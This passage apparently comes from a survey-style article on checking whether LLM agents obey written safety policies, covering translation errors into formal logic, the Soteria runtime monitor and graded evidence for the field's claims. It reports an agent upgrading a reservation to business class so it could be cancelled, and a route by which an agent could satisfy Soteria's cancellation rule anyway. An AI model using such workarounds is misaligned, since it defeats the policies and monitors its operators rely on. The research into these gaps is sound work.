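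Nobody has yet compared these methods on the same models, tasks and rules. Running Soteria with GPT-OSS-20B under the stricter audit would show how much a plan helps a weak model.

### Translating a policy into logic

All these systems depend on translating a written policy into formal rules, and a language model doing the translation can produce a well-formed formula that doesn't match the policy. For example, if a warehouse manager asks for two crates at the loading dock but the translation mentions only one, a planner will find a valid plan that delivers only one crate, and a checker will confirm it.

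*Planetarium* (2024) measured this kind of error with 145,918 planning problems and their English descriptions. It converts each translation and the correct answer into graphs of objects and relations, fills in details that the goals leave implicit, and tests whether the two graphs match. A translation that differs only in its names therefore still counts as correct. According to Dantas and colleagues, GPT-4o produced valid PDDL for 96.1 percent of problems, but only 24.8 percent had the right meaning. The best model with extra training got 34.2 percent right.

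Those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) let a model revise its translation after feedback from a parser, a planner and a second language model acting as critic. More translations then passed these checks, but many still differed from the reference answer. The pattern was the same for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison is sometimes too strict, because for many types of problem Rosa and colleagues could test only whether the translation had the same structure as the reference, and differently structured translations can mean the same thing.

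Planning problems also differ from safety rules. Dantas and colleagues report that translations into temporal logic had the correct meaning in 44.4 to 86.1 percent of cases, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities. These rates are better, but even the highest would leave about one rule in seven wrong.

Soteria deals with this by having researchers check the rules that a language model drafts. They go through the policy clause by clause, correcting formulas and adding missing ones. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 98 rules. A company could reuse the rules for every task of the same kind.

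The first check still missed some errors in the rules. The researchers corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the 100 percent conformance refers to rules they had improved after seeing how agents behaved. A company using the system for the first time would not yet have made such corrections.

One of the group's examples also suggests a remaining gap. An agent without a check upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. The researchers describe this as a workaround the policy doesn't permit, but the benchmark gave it full credit. Soteria would have made the agent first check whether any flights had already been flown, but its cancellation rule accepts any reservation that a lookup shows as business class. An agent could apparently satisfy that rule by upgrading the ticket and then looking it up again.

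In one version of interwhen, a model writes the policy as a specification in Lean, then the checking code, then a proof that the code matches the specification, so a person needs to review only the specification. The conflict checks developed for care robots could also reduce the review work by finding rules that contradict each other.

### How far to trust the figures

Dantas and colleagues graded nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine for rating how certain a body of evidence is. They started each claim at "High" and lowered it one level for each of four possible problems: weak study methods, conflicting results, a setting unlike real use, and too little data. Two claims fell to "Moderate" and seven to "Very Low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

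Two claims are rated Moderate. The first is that none of 16 agents scored above 60 percent on a large safety benchmark. The second is that language models write grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90 percent of the time, though this figure doesn't measure whether the formulas have the right meaning. The PDDL accuracy figures, the verifier tax and the 100 percent conformance of runtime monitors are rated Very Low.

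The grade for the verifier tax reflects one study on one benchmark, and no independent group has replicated its figures. Results from two other benchmarks give some support to the general pattern. On one, the best agent finished fewer than 40 percent of tasks while obeying every safety rule. On the other, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably, so the size of the gap depends on the agent's design.

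The grades also depend on judgement. GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low", and Dantas and colleagues say readers who prefer that convention should lower every rating by one level. A single reviewer selected the 38 studies. When three members of the survey team later screened the results of a repeated search, they agreed on most decisions but found 11 relevant studies the survey had missed.
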